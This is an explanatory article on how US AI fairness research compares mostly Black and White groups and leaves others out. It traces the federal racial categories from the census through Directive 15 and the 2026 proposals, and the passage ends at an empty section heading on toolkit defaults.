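# The Black/White binary in US AI fairness research and the groups it leaves out

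## What does it mean to test an AI system for racial bias, and what is the Black/White binary?

A fairness evaluation compares how an AI system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Researchers and companies run these tests on systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, who gets a job interview, or which defendants a court releases before trial. In US research, race is one of the characteristics they examine most, and they have often compared only Black and White people. Legal scholars in the 1990s called this habit of thought the Black/White binary. It leaves Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander, Indigenous, and Middle Eastern or North African people either outside the comparison or counted in a category that hides them.

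### How a fairness evaluation works

The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the tool's maker responded with its own analysis of the same data. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the dispute "a cornerstone of algorithmic fairness research". The case has all the parts of a fairness evaluation: a system (COMPAS), a decision that depends on it (detention or release), a protected attribute (a characteristic, here race, on which the law or the researcher forbids unfair differences), a set of groups (Black and White defendants), and an error rate to compare across them.

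Tests for racial bias rely mainly on two error rates. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes the true outcome as Y and the system's guess as Ŷ, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people with a true outcome of no whom the system marks yes. The false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of people with a true outcome of yes whom the system marks no. The variable A records each person's group, and the evaluator computes both rates separately for each group.

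Which type of error harms people depends on what "yes" means. If a court tool's "yes" means "will reoffend", a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. For lenders, "yes" usually means "creditworthy", so a false negative harms a good borrower by denying them credit. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes one common standard, equal opportunity, as an equal chance of approval for all creditworthy applicants. Equalised odds is stricter and requires both error rates to match across groups. Demographic parity ignores errors and requires the same share of "yes" decisions in each group. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same real frequency of the outcome in every group.

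Deleting race from a system's inputs does not remove the need to test it for racial bias. *Classification* explains that many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership, and that a model can reconstruct race by combining enough of them. The evaluator therefore needs to know the race of each person in the test, even when the system doesn't use race as an input. Many technology platforms never collect that information, or hold it for only a small fraction of their users, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes one company's attempt to work around the gap.

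Suppose a court tool labels 950 defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend, and the court later learns which of them did.

| Group | Did not reoffend | Of these, wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Reoffended | Of these, missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| White | 400 | 60 | 15% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Hispanic | 100 | 45 | 45% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

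A test that compares Black and White defendants uses only the first two rows. It finds a serious disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool flags Black defendants twice as often as White ones, and among people who did, it misses White defendants twice as often as Black ones. But the test omits the highest false positive rate in the table, which is 45 per cent for Hispanic defendants. If the developer adjusts the tool until the Black false positive rate matches the White rate of 15 per cent, the gap on that measure is zero and the tool passes, even though it still flags 45 of every 100 Hispanic defendants who would not have reoffended. The calculation cannot show this because the evaluator left Hispanic defendants out when choosing the values that A could take.

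### The binary and its neighbours

The phrase comes from US legal scholarship. Perea (1995), in *Ethnicity and the Constitution*, used the words "Black and White Binary Constitution" in a subtitle, and Perea (1997), in *The Black/White Binary Paradigm of Race*, gave the full account in the *California Law Review*. Perea borrowed the idea of a paradigm from the theory of science, where it means a shared framework that shapes which questions seem worth asking, and applied it to well-known books on race and a leading constitutional law casebook. Perea argues that these works presented race as a matter between Black and White people and so excluded Latinos from the discussion. Delgado (2012), in *Centennial Reflections on the California Law Review's Scholarship on Race*, credits the article with identifying the paradigm and holds that practically all US scholarship on race before about 1980 worked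 within it. Delgado also distinguishes describing the binary from objecting to it, since some scholars agree that it exists and think it justified. Alcoff (2003), in *Latino/as, Asian Americans, and the Black–White Binary*, defines the binary as the idea that the country consists of two racial groups and that people understand everyone else in relation to one of them.

Alcoff's second clause matters for AI testing because a researcher can compare two groups without dropping anyone from the data. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, found three two-way codings in papers from the field's main conference: Black/White, the most common, then White/non-White and Black/non-Black. These similar-looking codings give quite different answers when applied to the invented court tool's false positives, before any adjustment.

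| Coding | False positive rates compared | What happens to the Hispanic records |
|---|---|---|
| Black/White | Black 30%, White 15% | Dropped |
| White/non-White | White 15%, non-White 35% | Merged with the Black records |
| Black/non-Black | Black 30%, non-Black 21% | Absorbed into the comparison group |

Dropping a group means deleting its records. A researcher who uses a Black/White coding drops everyone the dataset labels Asian, Indigenous, Pacific Islander or "other", as well as Hispanic people if the dataset treats Hispanic as a separate race.

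Merging keeps the records but pools them with those of other groups. In the example, the non-White rate of 35 per cent matches neither the rate for Black defendants (30 per cent) nor the rate for Hispanic defendants (45 per cent), so Black people also lose their separate result. Pooling also treats the groups as similar enough to be described by one rate. Mickel (2024) objects in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that the experiences of, for example, Asian and Black people in the United States differ immensely. The White/non-White division does have a legal precedent. In 1973 the US Supreme Court classed Latino pupils with Black pupils in a school desegregation case from Denver.

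Absorption, which places a group inside the comparison group, is the least visible of the three and can also distort the finding about Black people. Counting Hispanic defendants as non-Black raises the comparison rate from 15 to 21 per cent and shrinks the measured disadvantage of Black defendants from 15 points to 9. After the developer's adjustment, the same coding would make the tool appear to favour Black defendants, whose rate would be 15 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for non-Black defendants. But White defendants would have the same rate as Black defendants, and the whole difference would come from errors about Hispanic people.

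In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) describe what researchers do to small groups when preparing a dataset as filtering, which corresponds to dropping, or aggregating, which includes both kinds of pooling. Anyone with the original file can undo either step. Absorption can also happen earlier, on the form that collects the data, and then no original file lists the group separately. People of Middle Eastern or North African descent are the main US example, since official categories have long placed them within White. Mickel points out that a developer whose records carry only that label cannot find out whether a model performs badly for this group.

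Multiracial people are even harder to trace. Of the 24 papers in which Abdu and colleagues found specific racial categories, three explained how they had classified multiracial people: one used a "mixed" label, one put them under "other", and one excluded them. Groups can also disappear partway through a paper. One paper in the sample presented results for seven categories, then five, then two. Asian and Hispanic are missing from the list of five, and it is unclear whether the researchers moved those people into "Other" or left them out.

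### Race, ethnicity and who does the classifying

The codings above treat race as a known fact about each person, but in practice somebody has to assign it, and the terms are ambiguous. Following work in race and ethnic studies, Mickel distinguishes race, which societies build on physical differences such as skin colour, from ethnicity, which rests on shared practices such as language, religion and ritual. The two categories overlap. Hispanic or Latino people, for example, share an ethnicity but may be of any race, so a dataset that offers "Black" and "Hispanic" as alternatives records a Black Hispanic person as only one of them.

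Racialisation is the process by which people attach racial meaning to others, and its results vary from place to place. South Africans have a separate category, Coloured, for people of mixed African ancestry whom Americans would generally regard as Black. Australians apply "Black" to Aboriginal people. Classification also varies within the United States, where some Filipinos identify culturally as Latino, schools tend to treat Filipinos as Asian, and researchers have classed them both ways. Users therefore learn little from a model's results for "Black" or "Asian" people unless they know how the dataset's makers assigned people to those categories.

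Racial labels also differ in whose judgement they record. Hanna and colleagues, adapting a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, distinguish several things that researchers measure as race. Racial identity is how people describe themselves when they can answer freely. Self-classification is the box they tick when a form limits their options. Observed race is what other people take them to be, at first sight or after hearing an accent or a surname. Reflected race is what they believe others take them to be. Phenotype covers appearance alone, such as skin colour or hair texture.

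A person's self-identified race can differ from the race others observe, and the two measures are useful for different questions. Self-identification helps explain voting or social networks. Discrimination depends more on observed race, because an employer or police officer acts on what they perceive. A fairness test that relies on self-reported race may therefore understate bias that operates through names or faces. Mickel gives the example of Dominicans, some of whom Americans see as Black but who may not call themselves Black, because in the Dominican Republic the word commonly refers to Haitians.

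Racial labels can also change over a person's lifetime. Hanna and colleagues cite research by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner in which people whose income rose became more likely to "lighten" their race in survey answers, and people who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to "darken" it. This complicates bias testing of criminal justice tools, because contact with the criminal justice system can change the variable that defines the groups.

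Even the COMPAS data, which hundreds of researchers have reanalysed, uses race labels of unknown origin. The Broward County records classify defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the county had assigned those labels, and he did not know. Police records elsewhere draw on self-description, state files or an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

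### Race as a social relation

Hanna and colleagues build a broader objection on this evidence. They argue that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals, recorded as one of a handful of values in a table column. They hold that race is better understood as a hierarchical relation between groups, which institutions produce and maintain. Standards such as equalised odds ignore this hierarchy. Their formulas would be the same if someone swapped the labels "Black" and "White", or replaced them with "left-handed" and "right-handed", so they treat every difference between groups as the same kind of difference.

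Hanna and colleagues also worry that error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcome were the truth, when the record may itself be a product of discrimination. They cite a survey of US police departments by Rashida Richardson and co-workers, which found that in nine of thirteen jurisdictions, predictive policing systems had taken in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, "reoffended" in the invented table partly measures the officers' decisions, and equal error rates would offer little reassurance that the system is fair.

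An earlier paper by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), described the resulting dilemma. A system that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality in its data, but a system that uses racial categories must rely on classifications that are unequal by definition. Benthall and Haynes proposed having an algorithm infer race-like groups from patterns of segregation, without using the official labels. Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject this solution. They argue that people would interpret the new groups as races anyway, and that groups that make sense for housing segregation may not make sense for courts or hiring. They also argue that race has effects in the world however artificial its origins, and that a substitute measure would fail to address those effects.

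This critique limits what extra categories can achieve, but it does not favour the Black/White test over a broader one. A table with six rows can treat race as a fixed trait just as a table with two can, but it can also detect harms that the two-row table cannot show. Critics and engineers are closer than they may appear on the need for some measurement. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, a company paper, accepts that race is a social construction and still concludes that important biases would go undetected without measuring it. Hanna and colleagues support reporting results by group, as long as researchers use the figures to describe a system and do not mistake equal numbers for justice. They ask researchers to say who assigned the labels and why those categories suit the question, and to collect more than one measure of race where possible. They also cite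 a test of how much the choice of measure matters, in which the sociologists Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways of measuring race as predictors of US inequality. A five-category version of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health.

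## Where do the official US racial categories come from, and who can change them?

Most race labels in US datasets come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (Directive 15), which sets the minimum racial and ethnic categories for federal data. People who test AI systems seldom find a group in their data if the directive has no category for it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), an agency within the White House, maintains the directive. OMB can revise it after inviting public comment, and has done so twice, in 1997 and 2024. The Census Bureau applies the directive in the census and its other surveys, but the Constitution gives Congress final authority over the census.

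The Trump administration has delayed the 2024 revision since taking office in 2025. In September 2026 it also proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census.

### The census before a common standard

Federal officials have recorded race in every census since the first, in 1790. That year, they sorted the population into free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, "all other free persons", and slaves. Each state's seats in Congress depended on the result, because the Constitution counted only three-fifths of the enslaved population and left out "Indians not taxed". The 1790 census identified only white people by race, so a free Black person and a Native person living among settlers could both fall under "all other free persons".

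Later officials added groups gradually. In 1850 they separated "mulatto" from Black. By 1870 enumerators nationwide could record someone as Chinese or "Indian" (American Indian), and in 1890 they could also record someone as Japanese. In 1920 officials added Filipino, Korean and "Hindu", a label for South Asians of any religion. They added Hawaiian, part-Hawaiian, Aleut and "Eskimo" in 1960, the first census after Alaska and Hawaii became states, and Vietnamese, Asian Indian, Samoan and Guamanian in 1980. Many of these entries were nationalities, but officials listed them beside White and Black as if they were races too.

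The census gave Mexican Americans their own racial category only once, in 1930. The Mexican government and Mexican American organisations objected, and for the 1940 census officials told enumerators to record Mexicans as white unless they were clearly Indian or of another race. In the previous section's terms, the census absorbed them into the White category.

Who decides a person's race on the census has also changed. Until 1960, enumerators generally decided it, often by sight. Households then began to fill in their own forms, and by 1970 most did. Census data therefore shifted from mostly observed race to mostly self-reported race.

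### Directive 15 in 1977 and 1997

To enforce the civil rights laws of the 1960s, federal officials needed racial statistics that they could compare between agencies, but no common list of categories existed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) attributes the original 1977 directive largely to these enforcement duties. It also describes the categories as sociopolitical constructs and not as an attempt to define race biologically.

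The 1977 directive listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. It classed Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, not a race. White included people with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. Each person could have only one race, so the child of a Korean mother and a White father had to be recorded as one or the other.

OMB's two main changes in 1997 were to split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" and to let people mark more than one race. Some campaigners had wanted a single "multiracial" box, but OMB chose to allow multiple marks, which record each race a person selects.

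The Census Bureau first let people mark more than one race in 2000, and 6.8 million people, or 2.4 per cent of the population, did so. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the count rose to 9 million (2.9 per cent) in 2010 and 33.8 million (10.2 per cent) in 2020. The count more than tripled in that last decade, but the Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, which put many people in two categories whom it would earlier have put in one.

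### Why Hispanic origin was a separate question

For decades after 1940, the Bureau estimated the Hispanic population indirectly, from clues such as Spanish surnames or the language spoken at home. In 1970 it asked a sample of households whether each person was of Spanish origin. In 1976 Congress required by law that federal agencies produce statistics on Americans of Spanish origin or descent, and from 1980 the Bureau asked every household the question.

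Asking about Hispanic origin separately from race made sense because people with roots in Latin America may have European, African, Indigenous or Asian ancestry, or several of these. With two questions, a Black Dominican could appear in the data as both Black and Hispanic, and the race figures remained comparable with earlier censuses.

Many people who answered yes to the Hispanic question then found no race on the list that they recognised as their own. Directive 15 has no leftover category, but the Census Bureau offers one, "some other race", which Congress has required as a condition of the bureau's funding since the mid-2000s. In 2020, according to OMB, 43.5 per cent of people who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as "some other race" alone. Counting those who also belonged to another category, "some other race" became the second-largest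 racial group in the 2020 census, after White and ahead of Black.

Suppose a researcher testing a model for fairness takes a dataset with these race labels, ignores the separate Hispanic column and keeps only the Black and White records. This removes Hispanic people recorded as "some other race" and leaves those recorded as Black or White in those groups, with nothing to identify them as Hispanic. Both effects are easy to miss because neither appears in the results.

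### The 2024 revision

OMB began a new review in June 2022, received more than 20,000 public comments and published the revised directive in March 2024. The revision replaces the two questions with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" It lists seven equal categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African (MENA), Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. People may select as many as they like, but one is enough, so a Hispanic person no longer has to choose a race as well.

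OMB added the MENA category and no longer includes people from that region in its definition of White. Its definition of American Indian or Alaska Native also no longer requires a person to maintain a tribal affiliation or community attachment.

By default, agencies must now also collect data on narrower groups within the seven categories. OMB chose the largest populations in the 2020 census for the tick boxes, so the boxes under Asian are Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese. An agency can request an exemption if it believes the burden or the privacy risk outweighs the benefit. Officials who record race by looking at someone need to use only the seven broad categories.

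The following examples show how the same people can appear in federal data under each version.

| Person | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanese American | White | White | MENA, detail Lebanese |
| Native Hawaiian | Asian or Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, detail Native Hawaiian |
| Child of a Korean and a White parent | One race only | Asian and White | Asian and White, detail Korean |
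| Mexican American who identifies with no listed race | Hispanic, and "other" in the census | Hispanic, and "some other race" in the census | Hispanic or Latino, detail Mexican |
| Black Dominican, on a form with separate questions in 1977 and 1997 | Black and Hispanic | Black and Hispanic | Both, if the person ticks both |

Even when agencies collect detailed data, they may not publish figures for narrow groups if doing so would compromise data quality or privacy. OMB notes that small samples are often the main obstacle. The revision is stricter about the seven broad categories and requires agencies to apply the same counting rules to all of them within a table. This rules out a common format in which one row counts Hispanic people of any race and the other rows exclude them.

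### The tests behind the combined question

The main evidence for the revision came from the Census Bureau's 2015 National Content Test. The Bureau sent different versions of the questions to a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million housing units, then conducted follow-up interviews in about 75,000 cases to learn how people understood the questions and preferred to identify. Far fewer Hispanic respondents chose "some other race" when given the combined question. People with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds generally selected the MENA category when it was available, although most Armenian, Somali and Sudanese respondents did not.

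Critics feared that the combined question would make Afro-Latinos harder to identify, because a Black Hispanic person might tick only "Hispanic". The evidence is mixed. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos, and the estimate was slightly higher when the combined question included detailed boxes and space to write. The working group that advised OMB also held cognitive interviews, in which participants explain how they understand a question. All the Afro-Latino participants had selected both Black and Hispanic when they were recruited, but about half selected only Hispanic on the combined question.

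The large test gives better evidence on population totals, since cognitive interviews are not meant to estimate them. The interviews do show that the mechanism the critics described affects some people. That matters for a fairness test, because losing even part of a small group can leave too few records to analyse. OMB adopted the combined question and made the problem a priority for further research.

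Small changes in wording can also change which categories people select. The working group wanted the instructions to include the phrase "Note, you may report more than one group". When researchers tested the phrase, noticeably fewer people selected more than one group, and OMB left it out.

### Delay and review since 2025

The 2024 directive gave agencies 18 months to publish plans for adopting the new categories and until 28 March 2029 to update their existing forms. In September 2025 OMB extended the deadline for the plans to March 2026, and in March 2026 it extended it again to March 2027. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), an NPR report, states that OMB also extended the final deadline for the forms to 28 September 2029 without explanation. An official at a White House agency said in 2025 that the administration was reconsidering the 2024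 changes.

The delay has already affected the American Community Survey, a large annual sample survey. In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) said it would use the combined question in both this survey and the 2030 census. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bureau was still citing the new standards for the 2027 survey. In a document dated 11 May, the Bureau then announced that it would keep the 1997 standards. The League of Women Voters objected that the change appeared in a supporting statement to OMB but not in the notice published for comment. The Bureau also used the 2020 race and ethnicity questions in its 2026 trial run for the 2030 census.

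Some other agencies have already adopted the new categories, so federal data now follow two standards. One agency can record a Lebanese American as Middle Eastern or North African while another records the same person as White.

Conservative opponents object to the directive itself. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argued in May 2026 that finer categories generate more grievances and encourage policies based on race. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy agenda, had called for a thorough review, citing fears that the new data would favour progressive causes. Supporters of the revision infer that the delay is political, because the Bureau had tested the question for more than a decade and seemed ready to use it. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The Center did not answer when Talking Points Memo asked whether its paper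 was in line with OMB's thinking, and OMB did not answer when asked whether it knew of the paper or used it.

### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau published a proposed rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form and from any other questionnaire the bureau uses to count the population. The rule would also exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide House seats among the states.

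The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) justifies removing the race and ethnicity questions on the grounds that the census's constitutional purpose is to apportion House seats. It argues that the count "should be colorblind" and treats race as an "immaterial" personal characteristic. The Bureau also expects a shorter form to raise response rates, and says that existing government records reduce the need to ask. *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the administration also considers the questions a privacy risk. The Bureau would still ask about race in the American Community Survey and elsewhere.

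Opponents dispute the claim that these other sources can replace the census. The American Community Survey reaches only a sample of households, and Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census staff director, told Axios (*Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, 2026) that the survey's race data are not "fine-grained enough" to enforce voting, housing and education law. The survey also depends on the census for its accuracy. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent demographers and population research centres, explain that statisticians use census totals to correct samples that do not match the population. If a group makes up 6 per cent of a city but only 4 per cent of a survey's respondents, statisticians can give each respondent from that group a weight of 1.5. Without a reliable census figure,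 they may not know that the group is underrepresented.

This argument has support outside civil rights organisations. The Insights Association, the trade body for market research, warns in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) of high costs for businesses that rely on the same figures.

Government records have different weaknesses. According to the Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers, many contain no race, an incomplete answer, or a label that someone else assigned. Records also have to be matched to the right person. *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), by former directors of the Bureau, cites a 2023 report in which the Bureau could not link nearly 6 million tax-agency records, about 2.7 per cent, to its files. The former directors were objecting to the rule's use of tax records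 to decide where people live, but any system that took race from linked records would face a similar problem. Contreras reports that the Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people, or whether records would replace their own answers. Civil rights advocates fear that the government would decide people's race for them.

The rule would also restrict how the Bureau protects confidentiality, which weakens the privacy argument. It would leave only two methods, coarsening (combining categories) and suppression (withholding figures). Small groups would probably lose the most detail, since their published counts are the most likely to identify individuals.

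The rule also cites the burden on respondents. The demographers reply that the census form is already extremely short and that people have been willing to answer its race questions. Against the colourblind argument, they argue that without data on groups, nobody can check whether a colourblind policy treats them equally. House Oversight Democrats (2026) add that the change would weaken enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, and the Latino civil rights organisation MALDEF (2026) expects the rule as a whole to make Latinos less visible. These objections show that the data have important uses, but they do not settle the constitutional question of whether the census itself must collect them, since apportionment requires only a total for each state.

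Contreras cites an outside analysis of 52,424 comments published by 16 October, in which 86 per cent opposed the proposed rule overall and 88 per cent discussed the race and ethnicity questions. The Bureau extended the comment deadline from 13 October to 2 November, by which time it had received nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). In the House of Representatives, 153 Democrats wrote in opposition and 45 Republicans in support. These figures do not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to comment on a federal rule.

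The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. The administration is due to send Congress its list of question topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027. New York's attorney general has said her office is exploring legal action, and a new president could reverse the plan after taking office in January 2029.

### How the categories reach fairness datasets

Directive 15 applies to federal agencies, but its categories reach other organisations through the forms those agencies require. Large private employers report the racial make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and mortgage lenders report the race and ethnicity of applicants under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Both use the federal categories in their own records. When a company later tests a hiring or lending model for bias, those records are often the only race data it has.

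Organisations can apply the same categories differently. The federal employment report counts every Hispanic worker only as Hispanic and divides the remaining workers by race, so a Black Hispanic employee does not appear as Black. Mortgage data record ethnicity and race separately, and since 2018 applicants have been able to give a narrower group such as Mexican or Korean. A researcher could therefore study Korean borrowers using the mortgage data, but not Korean employees using the employment report.

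Public research datasets still use categories from old versions of the directive long after OMB has replaced them. Adult, one of the most widely used datasets in fairness research, contains records from a 1994 federal survey, and researchers use it to test models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its race column has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. The first four are the races in the 1977 directive. The column has no Hispanic category, and Native Hawaiians share a label with Asians. Newer datasets built from the American Community Survey use the 1997 categories, with Hispanic origin in a separate column that researchers have to remember to include. Because the Census Bureau has kept the 1997 standards for 2027, people of Middle Eastern or North African descent will generally still be counted as White in the survey's main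 race column.

The census also supplies the population figures for the formulas that companies use to estimate people's race from surname and address when they have not asked for it directly. If the Bureau drops the race question in 2030 without an adequate replacement, those formulas will have to rely on answers from 2020 or earlier.

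## How common is the two-group comparison in fairness research, and why is it chosen?

Federal data have included at least four racial categories since 1977, but fairness researchers often reduce them to two. The most detailed count comes from Abdu and colleagues, who read 60 papers from the first years of FAccT, the field's main conference. Of the 24 papers that named specific racial categories, 11 compared Black and White people, and most of the 24 gave no reason for their choice of categories. The sample is small, and its newest papers date from 2020. No published survey appears to have repeated the count for later work, so the evidence on current practice is less complete.

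### What the surveys counted

Abdu and colleagues started with every FAccT paper from 2018 to 2020. They kept those that discussed race and had words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in their abstracts. They then excluded five extended abstracts because they were too short to explain their methods. One of the three researchers read and coded the remaining 60 papers.

In 24 of these papers, race served only as an example or a topic of general discussion. Another 12 included racial groups in a formal method without naming them, so that a user could substitute any groups. The other 24 named their categories, using 14 different schemes in total.

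| Scheme | Papers using it |
|---|---|
| Black/White | 11 |
| White/non-White | 3 |
| Black/non-Black | 2 |
| More than two racial groups | 8 |
| Skin tone in place of race | 2 |

The rows add up to 26 because some papers used more than one scheme. The eight papers with more than two groups used nine schemes, with little agreement among them. All nine included Black and White people, seven included Hispanic people and five included Asian people. The appendix gives no figure for Indigenous or MENA people because it puts all the longer schemes in a single row labelled "Other", but at most eight of the 24 papers could have reported a separate result for either group.

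Nine of the 24 papers justified their scheme. None used the exact census categories, although 27 of the 60 papers described race in terms of legal protection. Abdu and colleagues conclude that computer science has shaped the field's racial categories as much as the law has. They also warn that when choices go unexplained, a developer could pick whichever scheme makes a system look fair.

The researchers do not claim that their figures hold beyond their sample. The sample covers one academic conference and leaves out company and government testing, where practice may differ.

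Simson and colleagues did a broader survey, covering 142 papers from fairness and machine-learning conferences between 2014 and June 2021, but they tracked the coding of race in only one dataset, the COMPAS records. Of the 59 COMPAS papers that gave enough detail, 53 used two racial groups. Researchers dropped some defendants in 38 papers and pooled racial groups in 20, and only one paper kept all six original categories. None of the other 58 kept Asian or Native American defendants as a separate group.

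That is 90 per cent, compared with at most two-thirds in the FAccT sample. The COMPAS figure probably overstates how common the two-group comparison is across the field, because the dataset became famous through a Black/White comparison and later researchers had reason to repeat it. But it is also the more troubling figure, because the dataset included other groups and researchers removed them.

### The reasons researchers give

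Of the 60 FAccT papers, 13 gave a reason for their racial categories, and some gave several. Five appealed to the relevance of the categories, four each to the available data, technical limits and earlier research, and three to scientific virtues such as consistency.

Researchers who cite the data as the reason for their racial categories usually mean that somebody else chose them. One team working with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office combined race and ethnicity in a single field because the office's records did so. Another team, using court data, chose the scheme least affected by inconsistent labelling. These are good reasons when a file lacks a category or records it badly, but they don't explain why most of the COMPAS papers deleted categories that the file contained.

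A more serious difficulty is that some groups have very few people in the data. In a study of Twitter users, Borradaile and co-workers found that several groups appeared rarely or not at all, so for some analyses they pooled the smaller ones, leaving White, Black, Hispanic, "other" and "don't know". If a system makes errors about 5 of 20 people in a group, the observed error rate is 25 per cent, with a rough 95 per cent margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. With 2,000 people and the same error rate, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Pooling therefore gives a more precise estimate, but only for the pool as a whole. Borradaile's team still kept Hispanic people as a separate category, which shows that small numbers need not lead to a two-group test.

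Other researchers follow precedent. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems in 2018, they sorted faces by skin type and justified this by pointing to a scale that dermatologists use. A 2020 paper then cited their work as a reason to use skin colour too. Following precedent lets researchers compare their results, because they code the groups in the same way.

In practice, the comparisons are often less sound than they look. Simson and colleagues examined nine papers that used the same Portuguese bank-marketing dataset and found seven different combinations of file version, protected attribute and grouping. The attributes were age, job and marital status, not race, but the problem is the same. The team trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by equalised odds. The performance rankings were similar across combinations,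 with an average correlation of 0.75, but the equalised-odds rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, close to no relationship. A researcher looking for the fairest model would often have chosen a different one after regrouping the same customers.

Unlike the other reasons, the appeal to history supports studying this pair in particular. Slavery, segregation and discriminatory policy made the line between Black and White central to American institutions. *Racial categories in machine learning* treats the two labels as ranks in a hierarchy of status. Abdu and colleagues think every paper should explain why its categories matter in the setting it studies. By that standard, a researcher can defend a Black/White comparison only by explaining why it suits the particular system and the people it affects. For example, a general reference to US history would not explain why a test of a lender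 in Hawaii left out Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers.

These reasons come from the minority of researchers who gave one. Because two-group schemes are so common, Abdu and colleagues suspect that technical convenience matters more often than the stated reasons suggest. Simson and colleagues also suspect convenience, and add that using two groups makes it easier to benchmark algorithms against each other.

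### Methods that expect a 0 or a 1

In 2019, Sorelle Friedler and co-workers compared several methods for making models fairer. Some of the methods worked only with a protected attribute that had two values, so the team made a version of each dataset in which the privileged group was coded as 1 and everyone else as 0.

Two groups certainly make the arithmetic simpler. To check demographic parity, an evaluator subtracts one group's rate of "yes" decisions from the other's and gets a single number:

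P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Measuring a disparity doesn't require limiting the comparison to two groups. Five groups produce ten pairwise differences, but an evaluator can reduce them to one number by subtracting the lowest group rate from the highest, which is the definition Simson and colleagues use.

Training a model to remove the disparity is harder. One common technique limits the covariance between each person's group code and the score the model gives them. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the codes are 0 and 1, it equals

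p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where p is the share of people coded 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the two groups' average scores. When the training process pushes this quantity to zero, it makes the averages equal, as intended.

Now suppose there are three groups of equal size, coded 0, 1 and 2, with average scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The average code is 1, so the covariance is

⅓ × [(0 − 1) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 0.2 + (2 − 1) × 0.5] = 0

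The method would classify this model as fair, even though the middle group scores far below the other two. It fails because it treats the race codes as points on a scale, but races have no order.

A researcher can avoid the error by going back to two codes, but this creates another problem. Say White and Asian applicants both have an average score of 0.5, and Black applicants have an average of 0.2. If White people are coded 1 and everyone else 0, the non-White average is 0.35. The training process can then close the 0.15 gap by raising the Asian average to 0.8, which brings the non-White average up to 0.5 but leaves the Black average at 0.2.

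The better fix is to give each group its own column of zeros and ones and apply the covariance limit to every column. This takes more computation, and the limits for small groups use data from few people, but the covariances can all be zero only if the groups' averages are all equal.

Computing time can be a real constraint in other designs. Michael Kearns and co-workers wanted to audit a model by exhaustive search, and they kept the search manageable by protecting only two attributes, the percentages of White and Black people in each community. But some methods can handle more than two groups. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) presents a program that searches for the subset of a dataset that minimises a chosen measure of discrimination, whether there are two groups or more. Researchers who need to handle several groups can therefore use such a method, although an older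 benchmark may not include it.

### Defaults in the toolkits

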